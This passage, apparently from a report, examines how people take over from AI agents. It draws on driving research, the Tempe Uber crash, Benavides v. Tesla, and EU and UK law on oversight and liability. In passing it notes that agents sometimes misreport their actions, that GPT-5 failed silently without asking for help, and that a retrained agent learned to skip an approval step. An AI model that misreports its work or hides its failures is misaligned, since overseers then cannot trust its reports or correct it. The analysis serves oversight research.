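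People may also consider requests more carefully when they get fewer of them and each matters more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This comparison is not a fair test of attention, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another one. Still, it shows that the same users don't approve everything they see.

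On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic warns that it may not have stopped at the right moments. It mostly stopped to ask questions, such as which of several approaches the user preferred, not to have a person take over.

The case against agent gating is that the person arrives without context. The driving data give a rough idea of the delay this causes. The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds when drivers had to watch the road, and 2.80 seconds when the car monitored the road and drivers could do other things. Takeovers were still slower in the second case after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for urgency and other factors. The difference, about two thirds of a second, matters on a motorway. An office worker may need minutes to understand a half-finished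 expense form, but the form can usually wait.

A more serious danger is that people take the agent's silence as a sign that all is well. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a machine properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. If the trigger for requesting help is poor, silence is weak evidence that the agent is succeeding. In the *ProSoftArena* tests, GPT-5 never asked for help on basic tasks, although it failed nearly half of them, so an employee who relied on its requests would have missed those failures.

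Agent gating can also give people less practice as the agent improves. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience from their normal work. Five employees who share 30 requests a week handle six each. If retraining the agent cuts the total to two, each employee gets one request every two and a half weeks, and it is probably a harder one. By then, the employees may be less able to give the demonstrations the agent still needs.

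On balance, agent gating suits work that can wait, provided someone also checks a sample of the steps the agent didn't flag. It is much riskier when a person has only seconds to act. Having someone watch throughout isn't dependable in those cases either, because their attention may lapse.

### Agents that outperform the available experts

Bainbridge also called it an impossible task for a person to supervise a machine that engineers installed because it does the job better. The person can't repeat the machine's calculations in time, so they can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the machine is there because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person has no sound basis for overruling it.

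In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check was much better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands. Letting testers overrule it would have done far more harm than good, because they would have let through 800 commands that it blocked and stopped only six that it missed.

A person who is less accurate than the agent overall can still be worth calling, because only performance on the flagged steps matters. Suppose an agent gets 98% of all steps right and an employee would get 95%. The table shows what happens in 100 takeovers if the employee is right 80% of the time on flagged steps.

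| | Good trigger | Poor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would have been right | 60 | 93 |
| Employee is right | 80 | 80 |
| Effect of the takeovers | 20 fewer mistakes | 13 more mistakes |

In both cases, 20 of every 100 recorded demonstrations are wrong. With the good trigger, the recordings still improve on what the agent would have done, but with the poor trigger, an agent that copies them perfectly gets worse at those steps. Giving takeovers extra weight or approving them automatically then makes the problem worse.

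Developers can check whether the person's action or the agent's works more often by replaying takeovers in a copy of the program. If the agent's does, developers should not use the recordings from those situations as examples for it to copy.

A demonstration can be valuable even when the person is less skilled than the agent, because it may contain something the agent couldn't have known. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent worked. In one case, an aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to use different ones, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. A better search engine or a more capable agent could not make that choice without them. A person's correction is then evidence of what they want, even if they carry it out clumsily.

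A person may also be better at judging a task than at performing it. RLIF can still train a good agent in that case, because it learns from the person's decision to step in. This works only while the person can recognise a mistake. Once the agent's work is too complex for anyone to evaluate in the time available, the decision to step in becomes as unreliable as the demonstration.

### Remedies and their measured effects

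Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, and their third study compared it with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
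| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the paper's averages. The new interface did not help people catch any more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the ordinary interface. The main benefit was speed, and the main drawback was that people who missed a mistake felt more confident. With so few participants, both effects are uncertain. Weaver and DeLucia likewise found that giving drivers extra information during a takeover had no effect on their performance.

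Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual signal, although few studies made the comparison. Liang and colleagues concluded that takeovers go better when the warning is longer than the driver needs, but worse when it is much longer, partly because an early request can seem like a false alarm. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse. None of these experiments tested a request to an office worker, who can take minutes to respond.

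Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. This is one of the larger effects in the driving research, but it is an effect on the speed of the takeover, not its quality. Some studies repeated the same scenario, so drivers may have learned what was coming. The result also doesn't show how long the benefit of practice lasts.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give people so little practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their work without the agent, but neither paper tested this. For the expense agent, an employee could file 20 of every 1,000 claims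 by hand. At five minutes each, that would take 100 minutes, and it would also produce demonstrations of ordinary claims to balance those from takeovers.

*Limits on workload.* Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 17% of the dangerous commands at the start but only 5% later, which suggests that people should handle fewer requests at a time. But even at the starting rate, they would have missed about 83% of the commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts, but again did not test these on people who oversee agents.

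Mitchell and colleagues also suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's work to see whether the person catches them. Someone who misses too many could take a break or have more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can reveal a problem that approval rates hide. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Developers could reduce that risk by planting the mistakes in recordings that people review afterwards instead of in the live agent's work. However, this would test how well people review, not how well they take over.

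## Who is accountable when control changes hands

When a takeover goes wrong, or never happens, up to three parties may share responsibility: the *developer*, which trained the agent and set the conditions for handing over control; the *deployer*, which put it into use; and the person who was supposed to take over. Accountability can also mean different things. Accident investigators determine who caused the harm, criminal courts decide who deserves punishment for it, and civil courts decide who must pay for it, so they can reach different conclusions about the same event.

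### Five moments at which someone could prevent harm

People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. Suppose a company lets its expense agent pay claims as well as file them. The table covers four moments during a run and one later moment, after retraining has changed the agent's behaviour.

| Moment | Possible harm | Who could foresee it | Who could prevent it |
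|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The agent confidently pays the wrong account | The developer, by testing the trigger; the deployer, by checking a sample | The developer and the deployer |
| The wait | Nobody answers, and the agent pays after a time limit | The developer, which set the limit; the deployer, which arranges the staffing | The developer and the deployer |
| The takeover | The employee enters the wrong account number | The employee; the deployer, if it gave them too little training or time | The employee, given enough time and information |
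| After the handback | The agent overwrites the employee's correction | The developer; the employee, if the agent previews its next action | The developer; the employee, if the preview leaves time to object |
| After retraining | The agent copies the employee's shortcut on someone else's claim | The developer, by testing the new policy | The developer, by filtering the data or holding back the policy |

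The employee has direct control only during the takeover. A rule like CowPilot's five-second limit for objections doesn't make an absent employee responsible for the payment, because the developer decided that silence would count as consent.

A takeover can cause harm after retraining even if the employee did nothing wrong. Suppose a manager approves an urgent payment by phone, so the employee skips the approval page. The recording shows the skipped page but not the phone call, and the retrained agent starts skipping the page for everyone. The employee couldn't know whether the developer would use the recording, how much weight it would get or how the retrained agent would be tested. A deployer that retrains the agent on its employees' takeovers makes these choices itself and takes on responsibility for them.

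### Is anyone responsible for what a machine has learned?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is accountable for what a machine does. People are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The skipped approval page looks like one of these harms, since nobody told the agent to skip it.

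The weak step in this argument is inferring that nobody could foresee a harm because nobody could predict the action that caused it. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and random checks show that 0.5% of the unflagged ones are wrong, the developer can't say which payments will be wrong, but it can expect about five a day. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2015) responded to arguments like Matthias's by saying that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide whether to release a technology and who will answer for it. On this view, developers and deployers remain answerable throughout a run, including while someone else has control.

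That reply works better for compensation than for blame. A developer may test an agent carefully and still release one that makes a rare, costly mistake. It is fair for the developer to pay for the damage as a cost of doing business, but it may not deserve punishment. So a narrower version of Matthias's gap remains. The reply also doesn't excuse the person at the controls, since an employee who knowingly pays a friend's false claim is to blame whatever the developer did.

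Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried more about the wrong person being blamed than about nobody being blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Takeovers can lead to the same mistake because the log shows the employee's name next to the last action. But blaming an operator can be fair, so the term applies only when the blame exceeds the control the operator had.

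Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for human control that don't depend on who is holding the wheel:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. An agent that stops when the name on an account doesn't match the claim does this better than one that checks only whether the form is complete.
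- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

A takeover button guarantees neither tracking nor tracing. An employee who has five seconds to judge an unexplained payment can stop it, but doesn't understand enough to satisfy the tracing condition. An agent that nobody is watching might meet both conditions if it is well designed and a competent manager answers for it. Retraining an agent can also undo tracking. The account is useful for finding what is missing, but both conditions are matters of degree, and it doesn't specify how much understanding or warning is enough.

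### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

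| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 min 25 s before impact | The system warns that it is disengaging, and Vasquez takes control three seconds later |
| 6 s before | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 s before | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The classification switches among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s before | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert |
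| About 1 s before | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s before | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s before | Vasquez steers |
| 0.7 s after | Vasquez brakes |

The system discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

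The one-second pause was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the car did not alert her when one began. Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond to a handover alert earlier in the trip, so an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late for someone looking down. To give a useful warning, the system had to predict Herzberg's path sooner, not just sound the alert faster.

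The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so an operator watching the road would not have needed the alert. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and attributed that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds.

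The same investigation found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against over-trust contributed to the crash. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also stopped sending a second operator, and it rarely reviewed footage from the camera that filmed the operator. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, so these protections were feasible.

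The human-factors site Visual Expert calls it surprising that the investigators accepted that people lose vigilance when they monitor automation, but still named the operator's lapse as the probable cause and the company's failings only as contributing factors. The criticism has merit, because Uber had more ways to prevent such a lapse than Vasquez did. However, the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

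Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county's attorney, who found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter announcing this gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide, but pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). The defence argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that her one job was to watch the road.

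Elish's idea fits this criminal outcome better than it fits the investigation, which criticised Uber at length. Vasquez bore some blame, because she broke the rules of a job she had trained for, but she was the person nearest the crash and the only one punished. Matthias's gap hardly appears here, because investigators could list several people and organisations that might have prevented the death.

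### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to quantify responsibility in a similar case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

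McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph limit, on a type of road where the instructions told drivers not to use Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that the car had given him 23 "strikeouts" in three months, one of them on the same drive. A strikeout switched Autopilot off after the driver ignored warnings to pay attention, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

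The plaintiffs' experts identified three design defects, which Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, lists as follows:

1. A driver could switch Autopilot back on immediately after a strikeout.
2. Autopilot worked on any road with lane markings, although Tesla had designed it only for divided highways with limited access.
3. It did not alert McGee or brake when it detected obstacles.

Tesla blamed the driver, but before the trial Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go to the jury.

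The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million out of about $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the victims' position as bystanders was crucial. If the driver had sued instead, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most US states.

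Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If calculated from Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

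The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, objects only to the punitive damages. It argues that a company should not pay them in a case like this if it followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risks or was less at fault than someone else. It says Tesla met all three conditions. If the court accepted only this argument, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million.

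Much of the dispute is about what the ignored warnings prove. The foundation sees them as evidence that the driver disregarded clear instructions. The plaintiffs can answer that 23 strikeouts show the safeguard wasn't working, and that the car was counting them. Both readings are reasonable, which may be why the jury divided the fault. The same question would arise if an employee approved every request from an expense agent within a second.

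The verdict supports the view that a developer can remain answerable even if the nearest person is mostly to blame, but it gives less support for holding developers answerable for everything. In both crashes, someone who should have been watching failed to step in, so the cases offer little guidance on who is accountable when an agent's request for help goes unanswered, when it makes a mistake after a person hands back control, or when it learns a habit from a person's takeover.

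### European duties and compensation

The EU AI Act places duties on developers (which it calls providers) and deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

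These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

The two articles cover much of what went wrong in Tempe. Providing a stop button but no trained person to press it would breach Article 26. If that person were trained but lacked usable information, this would point to a breach of Article 14. But neither article sets a minimum warning time or determines who pays after an accident. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision. They add that the work of oversight falls almost entirely on users, although developers and deployers should share it.

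An agent that only files expense claims is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. They also would not have applied directly to either car, because road vehicles come under separate EU rules.

Articles 15 and 25 of the Act matter more for harm after retraining. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later learning. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Retraining on takeovers could count as a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or purpose and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment.

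Compensation is the subject of the new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Several of its rules bear on takeovers:

- A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that third party under national law.
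- Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

Under the first rule, the bystanders in a case like *Benavides* could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer instead of a third of it. The update rule makes the developer an obvious defendant when a retrained agent causes harm. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict its use. This defence is the closest the Directive comes to Matthias's gap, but it would rarely help a developer that could have found the defect by testing the retrained policy.

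The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a company whose agent pays the wrong account would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other national law.

### Transition demands and remote operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the period between a self-driving car issuing a *transition demand*, which requires its user to take over, and the user taking control. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

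While the car is driving itself, the user has immunity from prosecution for most offences that arise from how it drives. That immunity ends when the transition period does, even if the user hasn't touched the wheel. If the period is 10 seconds and the car runs a red light after five, the company behind the self-driving system is accountable. If the car does the same after 12, the user can face prosecution as the driver, although the company may still be in breach if the car didn't safely handle the user's failure to respond. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

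This division of responsibility is much clearer than a general duty to supervise. In Tempe, a comparable rule would have made the 0.2-second alert plainly inadequate. The rule still depends on the car requesting a takeover, so it helps only if the car detects that it needs one. For crashes that happen while a car is driving itself, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault.

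Where a car has no user inside, the 2024 Act requires a licensed operator, normally a company, to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Germany's 2021 rules on autonomous driving require a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but who doesn't drive. Its remote-driving rules, in force since December 2025, treat a person who steers from a control room as the driver. Only remote driving is a takeover in the sense used here, and it brings a driver's legal duties. The law could therefore give companies a reason to have staff advise vehicles instead of driving them, which would produce fewer demonstrations.

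The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers of advanced AI liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

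The liability rule would bring US law closer to the view that developers stay accountable throughout. It might cover the skipped approval page, which nobody intended and which could harm someone outside the company. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an error during a takeover, because the employee performed the action, not the model. Developers would then have a strong incentive to show that a person was in control at the time.

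### Records that would settle a dispute

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Which laws require it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at each step, with the threshold and policy version | Should the agent have asked for help? | The AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems but does not name confidence scores |
| Times of requests and responses | Did the person have enough time? | UN Regulation 157 and German law require request times for certain automated vehicles |
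| Who held control at each moment | Was it the agent's action or the person's? | The same vehicle rules |
| What the person could see and what they did | Could they have acted better? | None of these laws asks for a full record |
| The source of each training example | Which takeover taught the behaviour? | The AI Act requires documentation of where datasets came from and how people labelled them, but no trail for each example |

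UN Regulation 157 requires cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision to carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. Germany's Road Traffic Act similarly requires automated cars to store the time and position of each change of control and each request to take over. Neither crash involved a car of this kind. In Britain, the 2024 Act lets the government set requirements for collecting and sharing data. Nothing comparable applies to an agent that operates office software unless it counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

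*Benavides* shows how much can depend on such data. Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that it had a copy on its own servers (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*). In another fatal crash, in Texas, NTSB investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If the log had shown only "Autopilot on", investigators could have concluded that the wrong party was in control.

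A recorded confidence score doesn't show whether the developer was right to rely on it. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives the example of a medical system trained on adults that reports 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis. The score would explain why no takeover was triggered, but judging the developer's decision requires test results on similar cases for the policy version in use. The paper proposes tracking each uncertainty through recorded stages, from detection to resolution.

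The log should contain the agent's actual actions and not just its account of them, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing the summaries against the raw logs. They also suggest that people record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, which would help show whether they reached it independently or simply agreed with the agent. Both proposals have a drawback, because detailed records of how employees respond to an agent are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to assess performance or shift blame.

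To trace harm back to retraining, the developer would need records of both the run in which it occurred and the takeovers that entered the training data. For each takeover, the developer would need to know who or what performed it, which filters it passed, how much weight it received and which policy version it helped to train. The developer could then retrain without the suspect takeovers and test whether the agent still skips the approval page. This would be expensive for a large model, and the result could be unclear if the agent had learned the same habit from many demonstrations.

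Companies also have an incentive to keep few records. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, but a manufacturer can't disclose a record it never made. The Directive partly makes up for this by letting courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

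Even records that the law requires may be deleted before they are needed as evidence. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If an employee takes over from the agent on 1 March, the developer retrains it in June and the harm occurs in October, the deployer may already have deleted the log of the takeover. The Product Liability Directive generally gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In *Benavides*, the jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.
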